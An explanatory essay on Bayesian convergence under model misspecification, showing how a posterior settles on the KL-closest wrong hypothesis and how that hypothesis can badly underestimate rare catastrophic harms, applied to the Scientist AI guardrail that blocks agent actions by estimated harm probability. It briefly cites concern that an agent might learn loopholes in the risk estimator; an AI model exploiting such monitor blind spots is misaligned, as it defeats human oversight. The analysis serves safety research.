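# Bayesian convergence on the closest wrong model, and why that model can misjudge rare catastrophes

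## What a Bayesian harm estimate is, and what it means for every hypothesis to be wrong

Bayesian inference revises the probabilities of competing hypotheses as data arrive. The learner starts with a set of hypotheses and some degree of confidence in each, and every observation shifts confidence toward the hypotheses that gave it a higher probability. The best-known guarantees for the method assume that one of the hypotheses is true. In most real problems none is, and the learner usually becomes confident in the hypothesis closest to the truth, as measured by Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. That is good enough for many purposes, but some researchers now propose using Bayesian forecasts to stop AI systems from taking dangerous actions. Such a forecast has to be right about one rare event, which being right on average doesn't guarantee.

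Here, a hypothesis is a probability distribution over everything the learner might observe. AI papers also call it a theory or a world model. The learner's hypothesis class is the set of hypotheses to which it gives any weight at the start.

### From a drawer of coins to a harm estimate

*Bayesian Updating with Discrete Priors* (Orloff and Bloom, 2014) uses the example of a drawer of five coins. Two are fair (type A), two land heads 60 percent of the time (type B), and one lands heads 90 percent of the time (type C). Someone picks a coin at random and tosses it without showing which type it is. The prior is the probability of each type before the toss, which is 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2. The likelihood is the probability of the data under each hypothesis, so for one head it is 0.5, 0.6 and 0.9. Bayes' theorem multiplies each prior probability by its likelihood and rescales the products to sum to one,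 which gives the posterior. For type A, the product is 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2 and the three products sum to 0.62, so the posterior probability is 0.2 / 0.62, or about 0.32.

| Hypothesis | Prior | Likelihood of heads | Posterior after one head | Posterior after two heads | Posterior after one tail |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (0.5) | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.3226 | 0.2463 | 0.5263 |
| B (0.6) | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.3871 | 0.3547 | 0.4211 |
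| C (0.9) | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.2903 | 0.3990 | 0.0526 |

Type C starts with half the weight of each of the others but has the most weight after two heads. A tail on the first toss would have cut its weight to about 0.05, because C gives tails a probability of 0.1.

The posterior also yields forecasts. After one head, the probability that the next toss comes up heads is the average of 0.5, 0.6 and 0.9, weighted by the posterior, which is about 0.65. A Bayesian harm estimate has the same form. Let H be a harm event, a yes-or-no outcome whose probability someone wants to keep low, and let x be an action under consideration together with its circumstances. Each hypothesis τ gives a probability P(H = 1 | x, τ), and the learner, holding data D, averages them:

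P(H = 1 | x, D) = Σ P(τ | D) · P(H = 1 | x, τ), summed over the hypotheses τ.

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, treat harm in this way and leave open what counts as harmful. They also explain why a cautious user might not want the average. Suppose several experts have theories that fit the data equally well, and one of them is right, but nobody knows which. Averaging their harm probabilities works like a vote, and the correct expert may be outvoted. If the user takes the highest harm probability instead, it cannot be lower than the true one. Both methods are better justified if one of the experts is in fact right.

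### Measuring how wrong a hypothesis is

Suppose the coin came from somewhere else and lands heads 70 percent of the time. Types A, B and C are now all false. Type B looks nearest, but A and C are both off by 0.2, so this comparison doesn't show which of those two is closer. Hypotheses about more than a single coin don't have one number each to compare.

KL divergence supplies a common measure. For each possible outcome, take the logarithm of the ratio between the probability the truth gives and the probability the hypothesis gives, then average these logarithms over outcomes drawn from the truth:

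KL(truth ‖ hypothesis) = Σ truth(outcome) · ln [ truth(outcome) / hypothesis(outcome) ].

For type C, heads contribute ln(0.7/0.9) = −0.251 and tails contribute ln(0.3/0.1) = 1.099. Heads come up 70 percent of the time and tails 30 percent, so the divergence is 0.7 × (−0.251) + 0.3 × 1.099, or about 0.154 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). The same calculation gives 0.082 for type A and 0.022 for type B. B is therefore the KL-closest hypothesis, and A is closer than C even though both misstate the probability of heads by 0.2. The divergence is never negative, and it is zero only if the hypothesis matches the truth.

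KL divergence can also be measured with the log scores used to judge forecasts. The log score of a forecast is the logarithm of the probability it gave to what happened. Over many tosses of the 70 percent coin, type C averages −0.765 per toss and a forecaster who knew the coin would average −0.611. The difference, 0.154, is the KL divergence. The informed forecaster's average is the same whichever hypothesis we compare it with, so ranking hypotheses by average log score is the same as ranking them by KL divergence, and we can estimate the ranking from data without knowing the truth. *Bayesian inference under model misspecification* (Jewson, 2026) gives the usual defence of this score, which is that it is the only proper scoring rule that is also local. A scoring rule is proper if a forecaster does best on average by stating the true probabilities, and local if the score depends only on the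 probability given to the outcome that occurred.

The divergence depends on which distribution is the true one and which is the hypothesis. If a coin really lands heads 90 percent of the time and the hypothesis is 70 percent, the divergence is 0.116 nats. If the two are swapped, it is 0.154. Believing that a two-headed coin is fair gives a divergence of ln 2, about 0.69 nats, but believing that a fair coin is two-headed gives an infinite one, because tails do occur and the hypothesis assigns them zero probability. The divergence weights the error on each outcome by how often that outcome really occurs.

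### Why no hypothesis is usually true

Jewson calls a model correctly specified if some setting of its parameters gives the distribution that generated the data, and misspecified otherwise. *Epistemic Traps* (2026), which analyses AI systems as learners with flawed world models, calls a model misspecified if, for some action, the smallest KL divergence attainable within it is above zero. For the drawer and the 70 percent coin, that smallest divergence is 0.022. The opposite case, in which the hypothesis class contains the truth, is called realizability.

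Misspecification is normal in applied statistics. Jewson argues that the assumptions behind Bayes' rule almost never hold exactly, because data are increasingly high-dimensional and often observational rather than experimental, and that even some very complex models have this problem. The problem is worse for a model of the open world, because each hypothesis is a complete probability distribution. A single wrong probability, about hospital admissions or the behaviour of a software library for example, makes the whole hypothesis false. More data generally don't help, because they reduce the influence of the prior but don't change the hypothesis class.

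Bernardo and Smith named this situation in 1994. In their scheme, as *Bayesian Aggregation* (2019) describes it, a problem is M-closed if one of the candidate models is true, though nobody knows which. It is M-complete if the true model exists but is not among the candidates, and the analyst can still write down a fuller model to stand in for it. It is M-open if the truth is not among the candidates and the analyst cannot specify it, for lack of time, expertise or computing power. *Frequentist Oracle Properties of Bayesian Stacking Estimators* (2024) notes that statisticians do not entirely agree on the boundary between M-complete and M-open. *Model Averaging and its Use in Economics* (2017) uses "M-open" for every case in which the true model is missing, and judges it the more realistic setting for economics. A learner that has to forecast the consequences of arbitrary actions is M-open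 by either definition.

The same survey records an old objection that it is unclear what it means to assign a prior probability to a hypothesis one already knows to be false. One reply, which Jewson reviews, treats the posterior as the solution to an optimisation problem rather than as a measure of the probability of being true. Among all ways of spreading weight over the hypotheses, the posterior minimises the average negative log score on the data plus the KL divergence from the prior. On this reading, the weights remain meaningful when every hypothesis is wrong, provided one accepts the log score as the right measure of a hypothesis's worth. Someone who cares mainly about a rare harm has reason to hesitate before accepting that measure.

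*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) makes a serious case for the other side. It requires realizability, meaning that some hypothesis in the class is true, and supports this requirement by making the class enormous. The hypotheses are causal models written in natural language, mathematics and computer code of unrestricted length, with a prior that favours short descriptions. The class includes every known scientific model, by the Church–Turing thesis that a computer program can carry out any effective procedure. This is a fair answer to the worry that the language is too limited, but a weaker answer to the worry that every hypothesis is wrong, because known scientific models are themselves approximations and a physical machine can examine only a small part of an unlimited class.

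### The guardrail proposal

This matters most for the Scientist AI, a proposal that the Montreal nonprofit LawZero is developing. Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, in *The Scientist AI*, describe its core as an estimator of probabilities with no goals of its own, which users could ask whether a given action will harm humans. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) describes how such a predictor would act as a guardrail for another AI by estimating the probability that a proposed action leads to harm. If the estimate crosses a threshold, the system can block the action. In an example from *AI Safety* (2026), an AI agent proposes to deploy a software patch, and the surrounding system compares the predicted consequences with preset safety limits before allowing it. The 2026 version by Bengio and colleagues also applies the test to the predictor's own answers. The system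 withholds an answer if releasing it would raise the log-odds of harm, ln[p/(1 − p)], by a set amount compared with staying silent. These checks work only if the predictor's harm probabilities are right, or at least not too low.

### The question, and what it leaves aside

If 100 tosses of the 70 percent coin produce 70 heads, Bayes' rule gives type B a weight of 99.8 percent, and the forecast probability of heads on the next toss is 0.60. Further tosses will not move the forecast to 0.70, because a theorem Berk published in 1966 implies that the posterior keeps concentrating on the KL-closest hypothesis. The general question is whether, as data accumulate, the KL-closest hypothesis's harm probability, P(H = 1 | x, closest), approaches the true probability of harm for the same action, and if not, how far off it can be.

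The error does little damage in the coin example because the learner forecasts the same thing it has been observing. For a world model, KL divergence adds up errors over every kind of observation, and the harm event may contribute little or nothing to the total. A hypothesis might therefore predict ordinary observations well and still give the harm event a probability far below the true one. This combination can be called "harm blindness", though that is not an established term. The size of the error should be judged by ratio. If an action has a 1 in 100 chance of disaster and the closest hypothesis puts it at 1 in a million, the two numbers differ by less than 0.01, which would count as accurate in most forecasting, but a guardrail with a threshold of 1 in 1,000 would let the action through. An error in the other direction blocks useful actions, which is a different kind of problem.

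Two other failures can produce the same wrong number. One is too little data. A fair coin comes up heads twice in a row a quarter of the time, and the learner in the table then favours type C. More tosses of the coin will correct this error. A poor prior is mostly a problem of too little data, because enough independent data will overcome it if it gives the true hypothesis a small but positive weight. If it gives the true hypothesis no weight, the model is misspecified.

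The other is poor computation. No machine can calculate an exact posterior over rich world models, so in practice a neural network approximates it, and the approximation can be wrong where the posterior is right. In their 2024 paper, Bengio and colleagues list this as a separate open problem and add that an agent might learn to find loopholes in the risk estimator. The 2026 safety theorem of Bengio and colleagues concerns how far a trained predictor departs from the Bayesian posterior, and it uses that posterior to measure danger. They explicitly leave open whether the posterior recognises the relevant hazards. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) likewise puts one-off honest mistakes outside the safety case. A harm-blind hypothesis also makes honest mistakes, but they are not one-off, because it underestimates the harm every time the same action comes up. The usual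 warning signs of thin data or weak computation would not reveal this error. The learner with the 70 percent coin has done its arithmetic exactly and has little doubt left, but its favoured hypothesis is false.

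## How the posterior settles on the KL-closest hypothesis

Type B wins in the coin example because log scores add up over observations. Take two hypotheses, τ₁ and τ₂, and suppose that the observations x₁, …, xₙ are independent draws from the true distribution. Bayes' theorem multiplies the weight of each hypothesis by the probability it gave to each observation. The rescaling step affects both weights equally, so it cancels when we divide one by the other. Taking logarithms then turns the products into a sum:

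ln [ P(τ₁ | D) / P(τ₂ | D) ] = ln [ P(τ₁) / P(τ₂) ] + Σ ln [ τ₁(xᵢ) / τ₂(xᵢ) ], summed over the n observations.

The first term on the right is the prior log odds, which stay fixed. Each of the other terms is the margin by which τ₁ beat τ₂ in log score on one observation. To find the mean of this margin, write it as ln[truth(x)/τ₂(x)] − ln[truth(x)/τ₁(x)]. Averaged over data from the truth, the first part is the KL divergence of τ₂ and the second is that of τ₁, so

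mean margin per observation = KL(truth ‖ τ₂) − KL(truth ‖ τ₁).

By the law of large numbers, the average of many independent terms approaches their mean. If τ₁ is closer to the truth, the sum therefore grows roughly in proportion to n, and the odds in favour of τ₁ grow roughly like exp(n × the difference in divergence). When τ₁ is the KL-closest hypothesis in the class, this difference is called the excess divergence of τ₂. In a finite class, every other hypothesis loses weight at an exponential rate set by its excess divergence, so the posterior probability of the closest hypothesis tends to one, provided that no other hypothesis ties with it. The prior affects only the starting odds. The derivation uses the truth only as the source of the data, so the truth doesn't have to be in the class.

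For the coin that lands heads 70 percent of the time, each head adds ln(0.6/0.5) = 0.182 to the log odds of type B over type A, and each tail subtracts ln(0.5/0.4) = 0.223. The log odds rise by an average of 0.7 × 0.182 − 0.3 × 0.223, or about 0.061 per toss, which is the amount by which type A's KL divergence exceeds type B's. After 100 tosses with 70 heads, the odds are exp(6.07), or about 430 to 1. Another 100 tosses with the same proportion of heads would square the odds, to about 187,000 to 1.

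The margin from a single toss has a standard deviation of 0.186, three times its mean. Over n tosses, the total margin's mean grows in proportion to n but its standard deviation grows only in proportion to √n, so the noise matters less and less. Type A is still ahead of type B about 15 percent of the time after 10 tosses, and about 0.1 percent of the time after 100.

### Why confidence in a false hypothesis grows

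The posterior weights must sum to one, so they measure only how hypotheses within the class compare with each other. The table shows the learner's progress through runs in which exactly 70 percent of the tosses are heads. The last column compares type B with a coin that has a 70 percent chance of heads, which is not in the drawer.

| Tosses | Posterior weight of type B | Forecast probability of heads | How many times more probable the true coin makes the data than type B does |
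|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 60% | 0.591 | 1.2 |
| 100 | 99.8% | 0.600 | 8.7 |
| 1,000 | almost exactly 100% | 0.600 | 2.4 billion |

Type B gains weight even as evidence against it accumulates. Its likelihood relative to the true coin shrinks by a factor of exp(0.0216) per toss on average, where 0.0216 is its KL divergence. The likelihoods of types A and C shrink faster, so the weight they lose goes to type B after rescaling. If the drawer also held a 70 percent coin with a prior probability of one in a million, that coin would overtake type B after about 600 tosses, but with a prior probability of zero it never would.

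A posterior probability of 99.8 percent thus means that the alternatives in the class fit the data much worse than type B did. It is not the chance that type B is true. Bayes' rule doesn't check the data against type B's own forecasts, which would expose the problem, since 700 heads in 1,000 tosses is more than six standard deviations above the 600 that type B predicts.

### Berk's theorem and later refinements

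The derivation above covers a finite list of hypotheses. Berk (1966), in *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect*, studied the more general case, where the parameter may vary continuously. He proved that, under certain conditions, the posterior eventually lies within a set called the asymptotic carrier, which contains the hypotheses with the smallest KL divergence among those the prior allows. The set depends on the model, the prior's range and the true distribution of the data.

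The carrier may contain more than one point, and Berk gave an example in which the posterior never settles into any fixed distribution over it. When the model is correct, the carrier is just the true value, and the posterior converges to it. A second paper, Berk's *Consistency a Posteriori* (1970), gave conditions under which the posterior converges to a single point, again without assuming that the model is correct. Exponential models, which include the normal and coin-toss distributions, meet these conditions under mild assumptions.

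In a class with infinitely many hypotheses, some may lie arbitrarily close to the closest one, so we also need to know how fast the posterior narrows around it. Kleijn and van der Vaart (2006), in *Misspecification in Infinite-Dimensional Bayesian Statistics*, showed that the rate depends on how much prior weight lies near the closest hypothesis and on the complexity of the class, which they measure by the number of convex sets needed to cover the hypotheses at a given distance from the closest one. For models with a fixed number of parameters, the posterior's distance from the closest hypothesis can shrink like 1/√n, the same rate as is usual for a correct model. For mixtures of normal distributions, they obtained log n/√n, which is only slightly slower.

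When a smooth model with finitely many parameters is correct, the Bernstein–von Mises theorem implies that the posterior becomes a narrow normal distribution, or bell curve, around the best-fitting parameter value. A 95 percent credible interval, a range holding 95 percent of the posterior probability, then contains the true value in about 95 percent of repeated samples. Kleijn and van der Vaart (2012), in *The Bernstein-Von-Mises theorem under misspecification*, proved that a wrong model still produces a narrow bell curve, but around the KL-closest value. The curve's width, however, is generally wrong even as a measure of uncertainty about that value.

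In their example, the learner estimates a mean from n measurements and assumes a variance of 1, but the true variance is σ². Because the learner has fixed the variance, its 95 percent credible interval extends 1.96/√n on either side of the estimate, whatever σ is. An interval with the right coverage would extend 1.96σ/√n. If σ is 3, the learner's interval contains the KL-closest value only 49 percent of the time. If σ is 0.5, it does so more than 99.9 percent of the time. More data wouldn't change either figure, because the interval and the estimation error shrink at the same rate. If the model is wrong, narrow error bars on a harm estimate are weak evidence that the estimate is accurate.

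### Ties and near-ties

Grünwald and van Ommen (2014), in *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models*, illustrate a tie with a learner who believes that a coin lands heads either 20 percent or 80 percent of the time and gives both hypotheses equal prior weight. Each head multiplies the odds of the 80 percent hypothesis by 4 and each tail divides them by 4, so the odds are 4 raised to the number of heads minus the number of tails. If the coin is fair, both hypotheses are equally far from the truth, but the odds do not settle near even, because the gap between the number of heads and the number of tails typically grows with more flips.

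The log odds follow a random walk, which tends to move farther from zero as the tosses continue. If 53 of 100 tosses are heads, the odds for the 80 percent hypothesis are 4⁶, or 4,096 to 1. A fair coin tossed 100 times has a 62 percent chance of producing odds at least this lopsided in either direction. Further tosses can take the walk back across zero and far to the other side, so the learner may become nearly certain of one hypothesis and later nearly certain of the other.

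*Reproducible Model Selection Using Bagged Posteriors* (Huggins and Miller, 2020) proves a general version of this result. When two wrong models fit equally well, the posterior probability of the first is, in the limit, equally likely to be near 0 or near 1. Splitting the probability evenly between the two models would describe the evidence better.

Exact ties are rare. Kleijn and van der Vaart give an example they call somewhat artificial, in which the learner's normal distributions must have a mean of at least 1 or at most −1, while the true mean is 0. Near-ties, which Huggins and Miller analyse, are harder to dismiss. They show that the chance of the posterior favouring the better model depends on √n × (mean margin / standard deviation of the margin). While this quantity is small, the posterior is almost as likely to favour the worse model, even though it would eventually settle on the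 better one. If the coin in the two-hypothesis example lands heads 51 percent of the time, the 80 percent hypothesis is the closer one. After 1,000 tosses, the learner still has about a one in four chance of favouring the 20 percent hypothesis, and in most of those cases the odds in its favour exceed a million to one.

According to Huggins and Miller, this kind of false certainty had already appeared in Bayesian reconstructions of evolutionary trees, and similar cases occur in neuroscience and economics. It could also affect a harm estimate. Two hypotheses might fit the ordinary data about equally well, with different patterns of error, but disagree about how dangerous an action is. The learner would then settle on one of the two danger estimates by chance and hold it with great confidence.

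In another kind of tie, the posterior odds between the two hypotheses stay equal to the prior odds. This happens when the hypotheses assign the same probabilities to everything that can actually occur in the data and differ only elsewhere. Kleijn and van der Vaart point out that the data then can't distinguish them.

### Classes in which concentration is slow or fails

Even without a tie, misspecification can delay convergence. Suppose the coin in the two-hypothesis example lands heads 60 percent of the time, which makes the 80 percent hypothesis clearly closer. Grünwald and van Ommen calculate that after 50 tosses there is still about a 10 percent chance that this hypothesis is not ahead. If the coin really landed heads 80 percent of the time, the chance would be well under 1 in 10,000. The learner recovers in both cases, but a large class contains many bad hypotheses, and each has its own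 chance of fitting the data well for a while by luck.

Whether these lucky runs do lasting damage depends partly on whether the class is convex, meaning that every mixture of its hypotheses also belongs to it. The drawer of coins is not convex, because an even mixture of types A and C gives heads the true probability of 0.7 on each toss, but no single type does. Bayes' rule scores the three types separately, so A and C both lose their weight. The convex version of the drawer would hold every coin from 50 to 90 percent heads, including the true one.

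Grünwald and van Ommen demonstrated the problem in a regression task, where a learner predicts a number Y from inputs X. For half of the data points, X varies and Y is random noise around zero. The other half lie exactly at X = 0, Y = 0. The learner considers polynomial curves of increasing complexity and wrongly assumes that the noise has the same size everywhere. The KL-closest hypothesis is a flat line at zero, which is also the best possible prediction of Y. Yet with 100 data points the posterior favoured complicated curves far from flat. In a version with many separate input variables, the average squared error up to a sample size of 100 was about three times that of the closest hypothesis.

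This happened because a mixture of hypotheses scored better than any single hypothesis in it. By combining many complicated curves, the learner could make very sharp forecasts at X = 0, where half the points lay exactly on the line. The gain in log score there outweighed the losses at other values of X, so the learner's overall log score was better than that of the KL-closest hypothesis, even though its predictions of Y were poor over most of the range.

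With a large but fixed number of inputs, the learner did recover, though only after far more data than a correct model would have needed. Grünwald and Langford proved in 2007 that in an artificial classification problem with infinitely many parameters, the posterior never recovers and keeps moving from one bad hypothesis to another. Grünwald and van Ommen present their own case as an example of what can happen, and leave open how often it happens with real data. They propose tempering, which makes the posterior respond less strongly to each observation. A convex class would also avoid the problem, but for ordinary regression it would have to include mixtures of any number of normal distributions, which is impractical.

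The prior is also usually required to give some weight to hypotheses whose excess divergence is below any positive number, however small. Ramamoorthi, Sriram and Martin (2015), in *On Posterior Concentration in Misspecified Models*, show that this is not enough. In their first example, the data are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the target hypothesis spreads its probability evenly between 0 and 2. The prior gives weight to a sequence of other hypotheses, which put slightly less than half of their probability between 0 and 1 and the rest between 1 and 1.5. The excess divergence of these hypotheses falls toward zero along the sequence, so the prior meets the requirement.

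But the hypotheses never come to resemble the target. The target gives a probability of one quarter to values between 1.5 and 2, while every hypothesis gives that range zero. Because the data never exceed 1, a hypothesis can fit them almost as well as the target does, however it divides its probability above 1. A second example in the same paper shows that the posterior can miss the target even when the prior also covers hypotheses that resemble it. Ramamoorthi and colleagues obtain simpler guarantees for convex sets. If every hypothesis in such a set has an excess divergence above some fixed positive amount, and the prior meets the standard requirement, the whole set loses its posterior weight.

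### Observations that depend on each other

Unlike independent tosses, an AI system's observations of the world may each depend on many earlier ones. *Dynamics of Bayesian Updating with Dependent Data and Misspecified Models* (Shalizi, 2009) extends the theory to this setting. It replaces the law of large numbers with the weaker assumption that each hypothesis's average log score per time step converges. The KL divergence becomes a rate per time step, and the posterior density of a hypothesis still decays exponentially at its excess divergence rate.

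The result requires conditions on the prior and the true process together, and Shalizi notes that they can't be verified from the prior alone. The conditions are needed partly because a large class may contain hypotheses that fit the past too well. For any sequence observed so far, one hypothesis says that the sequence will repeat forever. It gives the past a probability of one, then fails as soon as the pattern breaks, but by then there is a new hypothesis of the same kind that fits all the data. Unless the prior gives such hypotheses very little weight, they can dominate the posterior even though each predicts badly. Shalizi's theorem also assumes that past log scores are a guide to future ones, which a learner entering new circumstances can't take for granted.

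### What the theorem leaves open about a particular event

Berk's theorem and its extensions identify the KL-closest hypothesis by its average log score. What that hypothesis implies about a particular event depends on the hypothesis class. It can be false and still be right about the quantity of interest. For example, Kleijn and van der Vaart show that a regression learner who wrongly assumes normally distributed errors can still recover the correct relationship between inputs and average outcomes, which is what most users of regression want.

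Shalizi gives a case in which forecasts become accurate while the posterior stays wrong about a simple question. A process produces a string of 0s and 1s in which the 1s always come in blocks of even length, so the sequence 010 never occurs. The learner's hypotheses let the next symbol depend on any fixed number of previous symbols, but never give a symbol a probability of exactly zero. All of these hypotheses are false, although those with longer memories can approximate the process as closely as desired. The posterior keeps moving toward longer memories, and its forecasts converge to the true probabilities. Yet every hypothesis implies that 010 is possible, so the learner remains completely certain that it is, however much data arrives. For a harm estimate this error would be fairly harmless, since it treats an impossible event as possible and gives it a shrinking probability, but the theorem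 doesn't make errors in this direction more likely than errors in the other.

A small KL divergence limits how far off the learner's forecasts can be. Shalizi proved a bound on the distance between those forecasts and the true probabilities, which implies that in the long run the forecast for any event at the next step is off by at most √h, where h is the smallest divergence rate in the class. For the drawer of coins, h is 0.0216, so the limit is about 0.15, and the actual error is 0.10. But for an event with a true probability of 0.01, a margin of 0.15 allows any forecast from 0 to 0.16.

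## How little a rare catastrophe counts in the KL divergence

A hypothesis can have a small KL divergence and a badly wrong harm probability because the divergence is an average, and a rare event contributes little to an average. To measure the contribution, divide each observation into the ordinary data O (text, sensor readings or test results, for example) and a record of whether the harm event H happened. The probability a hypothesis gives to the whole observation is its probability for O times its probability for H given O. Taking logarithms turns this product into a sum, and the result is the chain rule for KL divergence, which *Tight simulation of a distribution using conditional samples* (2025) lists as a well-known identity:

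KL(truth ‖ hypothesis) = KL for O + average over O of the KL for H given O.

The KL for O is the hypothesis's ordinary misfit, and the rest is its harm term. Suppose the truth gives the harm a probability of p and the hypothesis gives it q, whatever the ordinary data are. The harm term is then

p · ln(p/q) + (1 − p) · ln[(1 − p)/(1 − q)],

and when p and q are both small, this is very close to

p · ln(p/q) − p + q.

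Here ln(p/q) is the number of nats the hypothesis loses, compared with the truth, each time the harm happens. The harm happens in a fraction p of observations, so this loss averages only p · ln(p/q) per observation. A hypothesis that underestimates the probability of the harm also gains about p − q nats on each observation without harm, because it gave that outcome a slightly higher probability than the truth did.

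Because of the logarithm, the harm term also grows slowly as q shrinks. The term is 1.4p when q is a tenth of p and 8.2p when q is a ten-thousandth of p. Making q a thousand times smaller therefore makes the term only about six times larger.

Errors about ordinary events are not scaled down by a tiny probability. Their contribution to the divergence also grows with the number of quantities a hypothesis describes, because the divergences of independent quantities add up. Suppose 1,000 independent events each have a true probability of 50 percent. A hypothesis that assigns each of them 50.07 percent has a total divergence of 0.001 nats. If a harm has a true probability of 1 in 100,000 and a hypothesis assigns it 1 in a billion, that error contributes 0.000082 nats, less than a tenth as much.

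The average harm term can be small just because the action is rare, even if the harm is not improbable once someone takes the action. This is because the chain rule averages over O, which includes the circumstances and the action. In the earlier example, an action has a 1 in 100 chance of disaster, which a hypothesis puts at 1 in a million. The harm term is 0.082 nats on observations that involve the action. If only 1 observation in 1,000 involves it, the average falls to 0.000082 nats, the same as in the previous example. This is a problem for a guardrail, which is probably most useful for unusual actions.

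### Two hypotheses and one catastrophe

Suppose that a catastrophe has a true probability of 1 in 100,000 per observation, and that a learner gives equal prior weight to two hypotheses, A and B (not the coin types A and B). A is harm-blind because it gives the catastrophe a probability of 1 in a billion. B gives exactly the right probability, but its ordinary misfit is 0.001 nats larger than A's. This difference is small. If the ordinary data were tosses of a fair coin and A described them perfectly, B would do this much worse if it gave heads a probability of 52.2 percent.

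B's harm term is zero. A's is

10⁻⁵ × ln(10⁻⁵/10⁻⁹) − 10⁻⁵ + 10⁻⁹ = 0.000082 nats.

A is therefore closer to the truth by 0.001 − 0.000082, or about 0.00092 nats per observation. The odds in its favour grow exponentially at that rate. The table shows the result over 100,000 observations if the ordinary data contribute their average amount and the one expected catastrophe occurs.

| Source of evidence | Change in the log odds of A over B (nats) |
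|---|---|
| Ordinary data from 100,000 observations | +100.0 |
| 99,999 observations without a catastrophe | +1.0 |
| One catastrophe | −9.2 |
| Total | +91.8 |

The catastrophe multiplies the odds in favour of B by 10,000. But the ordinary data have multiplied the odds in favour of A by about 3 × 10⁴³, so the final odds still favour A by about 7 × 10³⁹ to 1. The learner still puts the probability of a catastrophe at the next observation at 1 in a billion.

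More data make this worse. In a million observations, the learner should see about ten catastrophes. Under A, the probability of seeing ten is about 3 × 10⁻³⁷, yet the learner's odds in favour of A would by then exceed 10³⁹⁸ to 1. Dividing ten catastrophes by a million observations would give the right harm probability. The learner can't do this because it has to choose between A and B, each of which ties one set of ordinary forecasts to one harm probability. A third hypothesis with A's ordinary forecasts and B's harm probability would fit the data better than either.

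With the ordinary data at their average, 100,000 observations would favor B over A only if they included at least 11 catastrophes. When the expected number is one, the chance of this is about 1 in 100 million.

A would lose its advantage if B's extra ordinary misfit were less than 0.000082 nats. To achieve that in the fair-coin comparison, B would have to assign heads a probability within about 0.6 percentage points of 50 percent. More generally, a hypothesis with the right harm probability loses to a harm-blind one whenever its extra ordinary misfit exceeds the harm-blind one's harm term. These numbers are invented, but a harm term this small is easy to exceed.

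### What a small divergence does guarantee

A small total divergence does place some limit on the harm error. Gerchinovitz, Ménard and Stoltz (2017), in *Fano's inequality for random variables*, describe the data-processing inequality, which implies that summarising the data cannot increase the KL divergence between two distributions. Recording only whether H occurred in each observation is one such summary, so if a hypothesis has a total divergence of at most ε, the divergence between p and q is also at most ε.

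This gives a floor on q. For any positive number x, ln x is at least 1 − 1/x. It follows that (1 − p) · ln[(1 − p)/(1 − q)] is never less than q − p, so the short formula for the harm term never overstates it. We then have

p · ln(p/q) − p + q ≤ ε.

Dropping the positive term q and rearranging gives

q ≥ p · exp(−1 − ε/p).

Pinsker's inequality gives a better-known limit. *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) states it in a form for yes-or-no events, which implies that |p − q| ≤ √(ε/2). For the drawer of coins, where the closest hypothesis had a divergence of 0.0216, this allows an error of up to 0.104. The actual error was 0.10, so the inequality can be almost exact for events of moderate probability. The next table applies both limits to rare events, with ε = 0.001.

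| True probability p | Lowest q the floor allows | Largest possible underestimate | Range of q that Pinsker's inequality allows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.0033 | 3-fold | 0 to 0.032 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.00014 | 7-fold | 0 to 0.023 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1.7 × 10⁻⁹ | 60,000-fold | 0 to 0.022 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1.4 × 10⁻⁴⁹ | 7 × 10⁴³-fold | 0 to 0.022 |

Pinsker's inequality allows q to be zero once p falls below √(ε/2), or 0.022. *Phase Transitions in Bandits with Switching Constraints* (2019) gives a version that is more useful at small p, for the case where q is less than p. It implies that p − q ≤ √(2pε), so q must be above zero whenever p is greater than 2ε, or 0.002. The paper also notes that any Pinsker-type bound that holds for all pairs of probabilities must be loose by a huge factor when the probabilities are small.

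The floor on q never reaches zero, but it becomes useless when p is much smaller than ε. When p equals ε, the underestimate can be at most 7-fold. When p is a tenth of ε, it can be 60,000-fold, and at a hundredth it has no practical limit. The bound is slightly loose for more common events (with ε = 0.001 nats and p = 0.01, the exact minimum is 0.0062 rather than 0.0033), but it is essentially exact for p = 1 in 100,000. At that p, a hypothesis could describe all the ordinary data perfectly, give the catastrophe a probability of 1.4 × 10⁻⁴⁹ and still have a total divergence of only 0.001 nats.

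Gerchinovitz and colleagues derive a related bound, p ≤ (KL + ln 2)/ln(1/q), which is simpler but much weaker for rare events. With ε = 0.001 and p = 0.01, it guarantees only that q is above about 7 × 10⁻³¹, because the ln 2 term allows for as much uncertainty as a fair coin toss has.

A guardrail has to work in the other direction, from the estimate q to the largest true probability p compatible with it. If A's total divergence were 0.001 nats, its estimate of 1 in a billion would be compatible with a true probability of up to about 1 in 10,000. That bound would be low enough for a guardrail meant to stop anything riskier than 1 in 1,000, but not for one with a limit of 1 in a million. The bound also assumes that every observation includes the action. If only 1 in 1,000 does, the true probability of harm when someone takes the action could be nearly 6 percent.

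Even this much reassurance requires knowing ε. Log scores are enough to rank hypotheses, but calculating the total divergence also requires the score that a forecaster who knew the truth would get, and nobody knows that score for a model of the open world.

Mathematicians who study rare events have found a similar limitation. In *Sensitivity Analysis for Rare Events based on Rényi Divergence*, Dupuis, Katsoulakis and colleagues (2018) note that bounds based on KL divergence suit typical quantities, and they use Rényi divergences for rare events. A Rényi divergence averages a power of the ratio between the true and the hypothesised probability, whereas KL divergence averages the logarithm of this ratio. Rényi divergence therefore responds strongly to any outcome that is far more probable in truth than under the hypothesis. In their scaling, the Rényi divergence of order 1 is the KL divergence.

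For hypothesis A's forecasts of the catastrophe, the Rényi divergence is 0.000082 at order 1 (the KL divergence), 0.048 at order 2 and 1.15 at order 3. The order-2 figure alone implies that an event A puts at 1 in a billion has a true probability of at most about 1 in 30,000. A learner whose best hypothesis had a small Rényi divergence of high order would therefore have real protection against harm blindness. But Bayes' rule ranks hypotheses by KL divergence, and a small KL divergence does not imply a small Rényi divergence of higher order.

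### Is KL divergence too sensitive to rare events?

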